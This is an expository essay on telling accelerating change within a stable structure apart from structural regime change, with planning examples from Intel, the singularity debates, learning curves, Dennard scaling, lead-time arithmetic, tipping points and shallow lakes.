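# Accelerating Change Within a Stable Structure and Structural Regime Change: How to Tell Them Apart and Plan for Each

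## Faster change and changed structure

A system such as an economy, an industry or a lake can change faster and faster while the relationships that govern it stay the same, which is acceleration within a stable structure. The relationships themselves can also change, which is structural regime change. Economists, statisticians, ecologists, energy planners and writers on the long-term future have had to distinguish the two, often under different names, because each calls for different preparation. If change is only accelerating, a planner can keep the old forecasting method and plan for larger numbers sooner. Once the structure has changed, the planner has to replace that method, because it will keep giving wrong answers even with new data.

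A planning model is the set of assumptions, written down or not, that a planner uses to get from present facts to expected results. In a savings account, for example, the balance is the quantity that changes, and the interest rate is a parameter, a number that sets the pace. The structure is what the saver takes as fixed, namely that the bank adds interest to the balance every year and hands over the money on request. If the rate rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the balance grows twice as fast, and a saver who knows the new rate can forecast as well as before. If the bank fails, the old formula gives the wrong answer at any interest rate. A regime is the period during which one structure holds, so the bank's failure ends a regime.

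Statisticians define structural change slightly differently. Hansen (1992) reasoned that a parametric model is completely described by its parameters, so the model is stable exactly when its parameters are. On that view, a move from 2 to 4 per cent is a structural break, a point at which the parameters of a fitted model change. The two usages are compatible, because a parameter belongs to the structure when the planner holds it fixed. The new rate therefore breaks a savings plan that assumes 2 per cent, but not one that uses whatever rate the bank announces.

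### Exponential and superexponential growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. At about 7 per cent a year, a quantity doubles every ten years:

| Year | Quantity | Gain over the decade | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | about 7% |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | about 7% |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | about 7% |
| 30 | 800 | 400 | about 7% |
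| 40 | 1,600 | 800 | about 7% |

The absolute gains get larger every decade, so anyone living through the fourth will feel that things are speeding up, even though the percentage growth rate has not increased.

In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself rises, so doubling times shorten. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before:

| Year | Quantity | Years since last doubling | Growth rate at that moment, per year |
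|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 5% |
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 10% |
| 15 | 400 | 5 | 20% |
| 17.5 | 800 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 18.75 | 1,600 | 1.25 | 80% |

If this second series continued on the same pattern, it would reach infinity in year 20. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic. Not all superexponential growth does this. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, the doubling time also shortens, but the quantity never becomes infinite.

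One equation describes both tables. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses a law for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the quantity, X′ is the amount it gains per unit of time, g is a constant, and φ is an exponent for how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more. Dividing by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ−1). When φ is 1, X drops out and the rate is constant, as in the first table. When φ is above 1, the rate rises with X. The second table has φ = 2 and g = 0.0005 throughout, so the doubling time shrinks from ten years to fifteen months while the law stays the same.

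So even very violent acceleration is no proof of a changed structure. The infinity in year 20 does tell a planner something, since no real quantity gets there: some limit that the equation leaves out must take hold first. Sandberg argues that such a model can still describe present and near-future growth accurately, though it will at some point cease to apply. (The long record of the world economy has been read in this way, and economists dispute the reading.)

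### Speed and structure are independent

Every combination of pace and structure occurs, including acceleration without structural change and structural change without acceleration. Three of the four cases below come from *Keynote Transcript* (Grove, 1998), a speech to management scholars by Andrew Grove, then chairman of the chip maker Intel. The other, on IQ scores, comes from the economist Robin Hanson in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

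| | Structure kept | Structure changed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Average IQ scores rose over the last century at a steady pace | From the late 1970s, small steel mills took the big mills' markets one product at a time |
| Fast | Chips kept improving, while each Intel processor still moved from the dearest to the cheapest computers in about three years | In 1984 a court judgment broke up the Bell telephone system |

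The change in steel was gradual. The small mills' first steel was good enough only for reinforcing bars, a low-margin business that the big integrated mills were content to lose. As their quality improved, the small mills moved into other bars, then structural steel, and finally plate, the last market left to the big mills. The big mills' plans assumed that low-cost producers could not make good steel, which became less true with each of these steps.

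A regime change can also be a slowdown. Sandberg pointed out in the same *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that world population growth had slowed to less than exponential, and that most models at the time projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion. Parents no longer needed as many children once their children were likely to survive and they could count on pensions. Anyone who had projected the earlier growth forward would have expected too much change.

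A regime change also does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a simple formal case, which he calls a linear takeover, where human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts far below it and gains the same amount every year. Machine intelligence eventually surpasses human intelligence, and an arrangement that depended on humans being more capable loses its basis. This will look sudden to people who pay little attention to differences below the human level.

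### Relative to whose model?

The Bell case also shows that the same judgment can break one planner's model and leave another's intact. Before 1984, a business paid what the Bell System charged. Afterwards it had to choose among suppliers and make their products work together. Grove wrote that this upheaval affected business purchasers, not consumers. A household that planned only to pick up the telephone and pay the bill could keep its model.

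What counts as a regime change therefore depends on the planning model, since a richer model can account for changes that a simpler one cannot. In *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Frydman and Tabor describe economic models that switch between recurring regimes according to a fixed probabilistic rule. They class these models as unchanging over time because the models already allow for such switches, for example from calm to turbulence. However, in a simple statistical model of US inflation, they found several shifts that did not recur, and a model that includes only the old regimes cannot represent a new one.

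Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" for the long-term future because a horizon implies an observer. He thought most people had already reached the point where they could no longer follow events.

This invites the objection that the distinction is only verbal. If whether an event is a regime change depends on whom one asks, then people who argue about whether a regime has ended may only be arguing about how to use a phrase. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in the same collection, raised a related problem about Vinge's singularity. He asked whether the singularity would have happened if some of the claims the word covers came true and others failed. He called this a "purely verbal question", though one worth clearing up so that people don't talk past one another.

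The objection holds against a bare claim that everything has changed, because no observation could settle that claim. It fails once a planner has stated what the plan assumes. Whether the structure has changed then depends on those assumptions, but it is still not a matter of opinion.

Intel's experience shows how the check works. The company assumed that a processor took about three years to move from the most expensive computers to the cheapest, and that cheap machines would therefore always contain obsolete parts and never sell well enough to matter. According to Grove, that time fell to between 12 and 18 months during 1997, and chips that Intel had introduced at the start of the year were in the cheapest machines by its end. Those machines were now good enough for many buyers, and their share of US retail sales, previously 3 to 5 per cent, reached 20 per cent. An outsider with no stake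 in Intel's strategy could have confirmed each of these facts, which together show that the stated assumption had failed.

However, the reply holds only for assumptions that somebody stated beforehand. A planner who wrote nothing down can always claim later that the model allowed for what happened, and a model that allows for everything gives no guidance. A professional habit also keeps the check from happening. *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, an essay on macroeconomics, complains that economists assume constancy twice, first when they write down a model with a constant structure and again when they estimate it as if the structure really had been constant.

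### Vinge's discarded models and Yudkowsky's three schools

Writers on the long-term future came to the distinction through the idea of a technological singularity. Vinge first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He presented the influential version ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create minds with greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He defined the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

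Vinge was explicit that faster progress alone would not amount to the structural change he had in mind. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress, and that without superhuman minds it would yield only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. For Vinge, the structure changes when the limit on the pace of progress changes. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would remove the human limit, as humans had removed the earlier one.

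Vinge predicted when the event would happen by extrapolating the steady improvement of computer hardware, so he used a regularity of the existing regime to predict when that regime would end. This is legitimate as long as the trend holds until the break, but the date is then only as reliable as the further assumption that enough hardware brings superhuman minds. Vinge himself allowed that people might fail to automate design work and that hardware improvement might level off as a result.

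In his later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) separated structure from speed even more clearly. He explained "singularity" as a place where the rules profoundly change, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. The transition might be "soft", taking years, with even its beginning and end open to debate, or "hard", taking perhaps less than 100 hours.

In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. If nobody could know anything about the world after the change, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good version of it. Hanson, too, saw a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than an opaque wall. Bostrom and Hanson have the stronger argument, because a planner whose model has failed still knows many things that did not depend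 on it.

By then the one word covered several theses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. (Sandberg credits Bostrom with the same grouping in 1998.)

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can date future inventions fairly precisely |
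| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human will make a future different in kind | That future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter ones, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away, at the speed of transistors, to minds far beyond human before it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what 2099 will be like. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out any such prediction. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, which holds that progress will outpace the old curve once the designers themselves run at machine speed. The strong event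 horizon and intelligence explosion claims also contradict each other, because predicting a rapid ascent is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon.

In planning-model terms, the first school's strong claim is that the structure stays the same. The other two say that it changes, but disagree about whether anyone can describe what replaces it. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others, and a smooth curve of progress up to today is compatible with all three. Some later writers kept the claims separate. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, argued for an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law would continue or that technological trends would be exponential.

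### Two meanings of "inflection point"

"Inflection point" causes similar confusion. In mathematics it is a point at which a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. The standard example is S-shaped logistic growth, which Sandberg writes as X′ = r(K − X)X, with K as the ceiling and r as a constant. The quantity X gains more each year until it reaches half of K, the inflection point, and less each year after that. The law does not change at that point. Because r and K stay the same, a planner who knew them could have forecast the slowdown from the start. An old list of frequently asked questions from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, once defined the singularity as such a point, the moment of fastest progress. Yudkowsky objected that the list gave no argument for this definition and drew no consequences from it.

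Grove's "strategic inflection point", by contrast, is a make-or-break juncture that follows a very large change, a "10X change", in a business, according to the *Los Angeles Times* review of his ideas, *How 'Paranoia' Has Helped Intel Rise to the Top* (1996). Grove's own criterion was that it forces a fundamental change of strategy: "Nothing less is sufficient." As an engineer, he liked to draw it as a bend in a curve, after which a firm climbs to new heights or declines. The drawing is misleading because the bend comes from how the firm responds, and the change in the business may be well advanced before any curve shows it. In 1997 Intel's main market segments still looked basically healthy, and average prices in US shops had fallen by about $100, which Grove thought too little to raise an alarm.

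A firm can pass a mathematical inflection point while its planning model still holds, as when sales level off at a ceiling the model allowed for. It can also be well into a strategic inflection point while its sales curve keeps its usual shape. Grove admitted that he had never found a satisfactory way to tell a strategic inflection point from the many ordinary changes a business faces every day.

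## Acceleration within a structure that holds, and how to plan for it

Several ordinary processes can keep growth going for decades without any change of structure. The simplest is reinvestment. Suppose a firm gets 50 cents of output a year from every dollar of equipment and spends a fifth of that output on more equipment. Ignoring wear and tear, its stock of equipment grows by 10 per cent a year (0.5 × 0.2) and doubles about every seven years. This continues as long as both numbers stay the same, however large the firm gets. The percentage rate rises only if a larger stock also makes each machine more productive, which is the case of φ above 1 in the growth equation that Sandberg discusses.

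### Learning curves

Costs can fall just as steadily because producers learn from practice. In 1936 Theodore Paul Wright published a study of what determines the cost of airplanes. The rule that bears his name, Wright's law, links the cost of a product to the number of units that producers have ever made:

c = c₁ × x^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how strongly experience lowers costs. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, so a product whose first unit costs $100 costs $80 at the second unit, $64 at the fourth and about $11 at the thousandth. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers applied the idea to wartime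 shipbuilding and then to private industry.

Forecasters often use time instead of experience and assume that costs fall by a constant percentage every year, which is a generalised form of Moore's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that the two rules can be compatible. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law makes costs fall at a steady rate of b × g. With b at 0.32, cumulative production that grows by 25 per cent a year gives a cost decline of about 7 per cent a year. If that growth drops to 10 per cent, the decline slows to about 3 per cent. A planner who had extrapolated the yearly decline would see a structural break at that point, while one who used Wright's law and tracked production would see no structural change.

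Past data rarely show which rule is right, because production usually grew steadily too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than Moore's law did, and that their errors were usually similar in size and direction. The choice matters most to someone who can influence production, such as a government that subsidises solar panels. Its orders bring the price down sooner under Wright's law, but not if costs simply fall with time.

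### Successive S-curves

A single design's performance tends to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, so no design improves forever. A field can still improve steadily if engineers introduce a new design before the old one stalls. If a new technology arrives every ten years, with the same S-shaped curve as its predecessor but a ceiling four times as high, the technologies' combined contribution quadruples over any ten-year period. The total doubles every five years on average, even though each technology levels off.

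Chip makers went through such a handover in the 1980s. As Horowitz, Alon and colleagues recount in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, nMOS, the dominant chip technology of the late 1970s, used more power as chips became more complex, and the last nMOS chips gave off more than 10 watts. The industry then switched to CMOS, which had existed since 1963 and ran processors at about a tenth of the power. This was a large change for circuit designers, but a customer who planned only for faster computers could keep the old forecast.

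Over longer periods the pattern can look smoother than it was. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) drew a single exponential between the top speeds of a steam locomotive of 1804 and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. It gives growth of 4.72 per cent a year over 211 years, a doubling every 15 years. Heller notes that speeds in between jumped whenever a new kind of vehicle came in, and he does not claim that the growth will continue. A stacked trend lasts only as long as somebody keeps finding successors, and past successes are weak evidence about whether the next one will arrive on time.

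### How well such trends predict costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether trends in technology costs continue. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each year in each record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead by extending the average change over the previous five years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

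Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Shocks are permanent in this model. If costs rise above the old trend line in a bad year, the next forecast starts from the higher level and does not assume that costs will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond derived how large the errors should then be. Measured in units of a technology's own yearly volatility, the expected squared error is

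(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The τ term comes from shocks that pile up, and the τ²/m term comes from having misjudged the trend in the first place. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times the yearly volatility at one year ahead, 7.7 times at ten years and 14 times at twenty. With sixteen past changes it is only about 4.3 times at ten years.

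Farmer and Lafond observed squared errors roughly twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they added one parameter to account for this, the same for every technology, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well at nearly all horizons.

The cost of solar panels, for example, had fallen by about 10 per cent a year, with a volatility of about 15 per cent, and stood at 82 cents per watt in 2013. With Farmer and Lafond's parameters, the median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, and one standard deviation is a factor of nearly three in either direction. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The range is wide, but a planner can use it, and it shows the uncertainty that a single number would leave out.

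The data include several structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but the measured forecast errors include their effect. They concluded that breaks occur but are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Errors also shrank as they used more past data, as one would expect if the underlying rates had stayed constant. More than 11 years ahead, though, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

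The test has two weaknesses for a planner. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972. More seriously, Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies by looking at the whole record, including the years they later forecast. They excluded nuclear electricity because its cost had risen. A planner in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out, and for several decades expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. The error ranges therefore apply best to a technology that already has a record of improvement.

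### Moore's law and the industry's roadmaps

Gordon Moore, later the chief executive of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. Moore's law, as usually stated, is that the number doubles every two years. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 40 per cent a year, four times as fast as the cost of solar panels.

Part of this regularity came from planning. A chip maker cannot move to smaller transistors on its own, because it needs new lithography machines, materials and design software from other companies, and those companies have to start work years in advance. From the early 1990s the US industry published a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. It gave the due date and requirements for each coming generation of chips, including feature size and voltage, and marked the targets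 that nobody yet knew how to meet. Suppliers could then invest in machines for chips that did not exist yet, and a chip maker tempted to slow down had to assume that its rivals would keep to the schedule.

Researchers worked to the same targets. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) took the silicon thickness for a transistor studied at IBM directly from the international roadmap.

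While firms could keep to the timetable, their commitment to it made the trend more dependable than a mere extrapolation. But because everyone was working hard to keep progress smooth, a planner could learn little from years of smooth progress about how close a physical limit was.

### The assumption that failed

The industry and its customers expected each generation of chips to have smaller transistors and to run faster without running hotter. Robert Dennard worked out in 1974 why this was possible. If a new generation shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lowers the voltage by the same factor, each transistor takes up half the area. Its current also falls to 0.7, so its power, which is voltage times current, falls to half. Twice as many transistors fit on the chip at half the power each, so the chip gives off the same heat, while every transistor switches about 1.4 times as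 fast. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. For 30 years, Horowitz and colleagues wrote, designers could count on it to rescue projects that would otherwise have missed their performance or power targets.

The assumption that voltage would keep falling with size failed. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a threshold voltage, but it leaks a little current even below that threshold, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because how sharply the current cuts off depends on temperature, not size. If the threshold stays fixed, lowering the supply voltage makes the chip slower. According to Dennard and colleagues, leakage was a significant part of total power by the 90-nanometre generation. Lowering the threshold and supply voltages further would have increased the power needed for a given performance. They projected that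 if voltage were held constant, power per unit of area would double with each generation.

The end of Dennard scaling was foreseeable in principle, since Dennard's original paper had already noted that not all the voltages could scale, as Horowitz and colleagues point out. But nobody knew when it would come, and sources still date it differently. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onwards, and in fast processors from the generation before. *Mind the hubris* (2022), a critique of ever more complex models, puts the end between 2004 and 2006. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives 2007, when clock speeds stopped rising and chip makers redesigned the transistor's gate with a new insulator.

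Voltage reductions slowed first and clock speeds stopped rising last, so anyone who watched only clock speed noticed the problem late. Designers had also hidden it by raising clock speeds faster than transistors were speeding up. That helped push power per unit of area up thirtyfold over about two decades, which used up the chips' room for extra heat.

*How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) notes that the number of transistors on a chip kept rising after about 2005, even though it no longer made sense to add them to a single processor. A plan still worked if it needed only more transistors, but not if it needed one program to run faster every year.

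Chip designers responded by starting from a power budget instead of building the fastest circuit they could, which would now almost certainly run too hot. They began to optimise voltage for each design rather than take it from the scaling rules. They also put several slower processors on one chip. Two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed, and they use less power because each operation takes less energy when it runs slowly. Dennard and colleagues projected that with slightly lower voltages, two further generations would allow four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32 per cent faster, for the same total power. Designers also added specialised circuits and switched off idle parts of the chip.

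Much of the remaining work fell to programmers. Old software would no longer speed up by itself, and extra processors help only with work that a program can split among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast. Climate modellers were among those who had planned around the old trend, having used each gain in computing to build finer-grained models.

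Since then the doubling time may have been getting longer. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) describes the limit as a wall that starts soft and gets harder, with growth slowing gradually instead of stopping. A planner who relies on such a trend has to keep re-estimating the doubling time even if the trend never breaks.

### Lead time and doubling time

When a trend does hold, the planner's main problem is that measures take time. Let L be the lead time, from deciding on a measure to having it in effect, and let D be the doubling time of demand. By the time the measure takes effect, demand will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D):

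| Doubling time | Lead time 2 years | Lead time 5 years | Lead time 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 10 years | 1.15 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 5 years | 1.32 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 9 months | 6.3 | 102 | about 10,000 |

A long steady trend, such as electricity demand before the 1970s, typically doubles in ten years. New computing capacity for artificial intelligence is doubling every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

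The planner can use the same numbers to decide when to order an expansion. If the expansion takes five years and demand doubles every ten, the planner has to order it when demand reaches 71 per cent of existing capacity (1 divided by 1.41). If demand doubles every five years, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it doubles every two years, the threshold is 18 per cent, when more than four-fifths of the capacity is idle and no one can see a shortage. Such an order is hard to defend in a budget meeting, but five years later demand will have filled the old capacity. The planner also has to size the expansion for demand at completion, because one sized for demand at the time of the order will be too small when it opens.

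Mistakes about the growth rate also matter more when growth is fast. Suppose the lead time is five years and the true doubling time is a fifth shorter than the planner thinks. Demand then ends up 9 per cent higher than planned if the assumed doubling time is ten years, and 54 per cent higher if it is two years.

The time between reviews should shrink along with the doubling time. To keep demand from growing by more than 20 per cent between reviews, a planner has to review about four times per doubling. That means about every two and a half years when demand doubles in ten years, every six months when it doubles in two, and every ten weeks when it doubles in nine months. An annual budget cycle is fine for the first case but much too slow for the last.

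At some point better forecasting stops helping. If demand will multiply a hundredfold before a measure takes effect, a small error in the doubling time makes any estimate of how large the measure should be badly wrong. Shortening the lead time L then makes more sense, for example by getting permits and sites ready in advance or by building in small units. Each doubling time cut from L halves the growth factor that the planner has to anticipate.

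### When it pays to wait

Lead times are a reason to act early, but the same exponential trend can be a reason to wait when it improves the planner's own tools. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, December 1999) works this out for astronomers with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. The paper is partly a joke, and recommends spending the wait at the beach, but its mathematics is sound.

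Suppose a job would take T months on a computer bought today, and the speed available for the same money doubles every D months. If the buyer waits s months, the job itself takes T × 2^(−s/D) months, so the total time to the result is

F(s) = s + T × 2^(−s/D)

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. The best moment to start is when the two effects are equal. Setting the derivative of F to zero gives

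2^(s/D) = T × ln 2 / D

and therefore the best wait is

s* = (D/ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2 / D)

This is positive only if T is greater than D/ln 2. For D = 18 months the threshold is about 26 months, so any shorter job finishes soonest if it starts now. A longer job finishes soonest if the buyer waits until new machines could do it in about 26 months. For a job of T = 60 months, that means waiting about 22 months and finishing after about 48, a year earlier than if the job had started at once.

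All of this depends on the doubling. Suppose instead that progress stops for good at month 6. Computers are by then 1.26 times as fast as at the start, so the job takes 47.6 months from whenever it begins:

| Start of the job | Total if doubling continues | Total if doubling stops at month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 60 months | 60 months |
| Month 6 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Month 12 | 49.8 | 59.6 |
| Month 21.7 (best wait) | 47.7 | 69.4 |

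A buyer who sticks to the original schedule finishes after about 69 months, later than if they had started immediately, because they keep waiting after the reason for waiting has gone. If the buyer instead checks the market and starts by month 12, the job finishes slightly sooner than if it had started immediately.

The table also suggests that a buyer can limit the risk by waiting only 12 months. That wait saves about 10 of the 12 months that the best wait would save, and it leaves the buyer no worse off if progress stops at month 6. The last ten months of the best wait save only about two more months and carry nearly all of the risk. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation for scientists who run computer simulations, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

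The formula also assumes that the buyer purchases once and cannot move a half-finished job to a faster machine. If moving the job is easy, there is much less reason to wait. It also leaves out anything people learn by starting and any value in partial results.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to interstellar voyages. A faster ship may overtake travellers who leave today, so every generation has a reason to leave the trip to the next one. Kennedy called this an incentive trap and showed that there is a departure date after which waiting no longer helps. For Barnard's Star, six light-years away, and speeds that grow by 1.4 per cent a year, the shortest total time, including the wait, was 712 years from 2006. In the paper's closing paragraph, quoted by Centauri Dreams, he said a single breakthrough was unlikely to upset such a calculation, because overall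 growth is the sum of many connected sectors. But he noted that leaving earlier may be better if the growth rate changes.

The answer depends heavily on that rate. At 1.4 per cent a year, waiting leads to an earlier arrival on any trip that would now take more than about 72 years. With the faster historical growth that Heller found, the threshold drops to about 22 years, and the earliest arrival on a trip that would now take 100 years comes from waiting 33 years and arriving 55 years from now. Kennedy and Heller use the same formula for ordinary speeds but put different trends into it.

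Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* calculates how long a training run for a large AI model should last if the developer has a fixed deadline and wants the most computation for its money. The answer is again D/ln 2, or about three and a half years when only hardware improvement is counted. A later Epoch AI estimate that includes better algorithms puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14.

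*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared this model with 95 actual runs. The longest lasted six months, which fits all but the strictest version of the limit. But the developers did not time their runs the way the model assumes. On average, their chips were two and a half years out of date. The formula also assumes that hardware improves a little every day, whereas new chips come out only every year or two. Most runs were too short for a new chip to appear before they ended, so a delayed start would not have given the developer better hardware.

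## How a structure changes

Expansion schedules and waiting rules work only while the trend behind them continues. A physical limit can end a trend, as happened with Dennard scaling, but structures also change in other ways. A system can pass a tipping point, a small sector can grow until it dominates the total, a constraint can stop binding, and people can change their behaviour in response to the plan. These mechanisms differ in how much warning precedes them and how hard they are to reverse.

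### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further push moves a system to a different stable state. A simple equation with this property is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast x changes, and r is an outside condition that shifts slowly. The system is in equilibrium when dx/dt is zero. An equilibrium is stable if x returns to it after a small disturbance.

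When r is 0, the equilibria are at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are stable. The middle one is unstable and acts as a boundary, so x moves to −1 if it starts below 0 and to 1 if it starts above 0.

Suppose the system is in the lower state and r slowly rises. The lower state and the boundary move towards each other and meet at a point called a fold, where the slope of r + x − x³ is zero. There, 1 − 3x² = 0, so x = −0.577, and the equilibrium condition r = x³ − x gives r = 0.385. Once r passes that value, the lower state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper one, near 1.155.

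Lowering r back to 0.38 does not return the system to the lower state, because the upper state is still stable there. The upper state disappears only when r falls below −0.385. Undoing the transition therefore takes a larger reversal of conditions than the change that caused it, which is called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, the state of the system depends on its history.

The table shows how much notice a planner gets as r approaches the threshold:

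| r | Lower stable state | Push needed to cross the boundary | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.35 | −0.71 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 3.7 |
| 0.384 | −0.60 | 0.05 | 8.7 |

The state moves only from −1 to −0.6, which gives little sign of an approaching collapse, but recovery from a small disturbance becomes 25 times slower. A small displacement u from the stable state x* changes at the rate du/dt = (1 − 3x*²)u, so it shrinks at a relative rate of 3x*² − 1. This relative rate is 2 when r is 0 and falls to zero at the threshold. Researchers look for this slowing in the random fluctuations of real systems as an early-warning signal.

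*Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) derives that, close to a fold, which is one kind of threshold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold. Recovery time therefore doubles when that distance falls to a quarter. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) gives a different rule for three other kinds of threshold, where the same reduction in distance makes recovery four times slower. A planner who sees recovery slow down cannot work out how far away the threshold is without knowing which kind it is.

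A shock can also tip a system before r reaches 0.385. At r = 0.38, a shock of 0.11 is enough, though it would have faded quickly at r = 0. Some systems also tip because conditions change too fast for them to keep up. *Hopf bifurcations in fast/slow systems with rate-dependent tipping* (2016) analyses a model that tips when the speed of the change exceeds a critical rate.

There may still be time to act after r has crossed the threshold. If r rises to 0.395 and stays there, x takes about 14 units of time to climb from −0.6 to 0, then less than 2 to go from 0 to 1. If someone brings r back to 0.3 while x is still below −0.34, x returns to the lower state. Once x has passed −0.34, lowering r to 0.3 no longer brings it back. So a collapse can look like a slow drift in its early part, when it is easiest to reverse.

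### Shallow lakes

Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues (1993) argued in *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes* that a shallow lake can have two stable states at the same nutrient level, one clear with plants on the bottom and one turbid with algae. Ecologists had previously treated a lake's murkiness as a smooth function of its nutrient level. Plants keep the water clear by holding down sediment, competing with algae for nutrients and sheltering tiny algae-eating animals from fish. Clear water lets in the light that plants need. If the water becomes too murky, the plants die and these effects stop.

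In the lake, the nutrient level corresponds to r. As nutrients build up, the lake stays clear but its margin of safety shrinks. Scheffer and colleagues expected the effect only in shallow lakes of fairly even depth, where plants can cover most of the bottom and lose their light at about the same time.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which averages 1.5 metres deep, has one of the longer monitoring records. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues analysed more than 30 years of it in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. Sewage and farm runoff had enriched the lake, and its underwater meadows disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the authorities cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1. Phosphorus and algae soon dropped to about a quarter of their peak levels.

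The water stayed murky anyway because wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring up sediment that plants no longer held in place. Plants returned to the shallowest areas around 1990, after phosphorus had fallen below 0.10. Commercial fishing then reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare, and the whole lake was clear from 1996, 17 years after the phosphorus cut. A manager who expected the plants to return at the phosphorus level where they had vanished would have set a target twice as high as needed.

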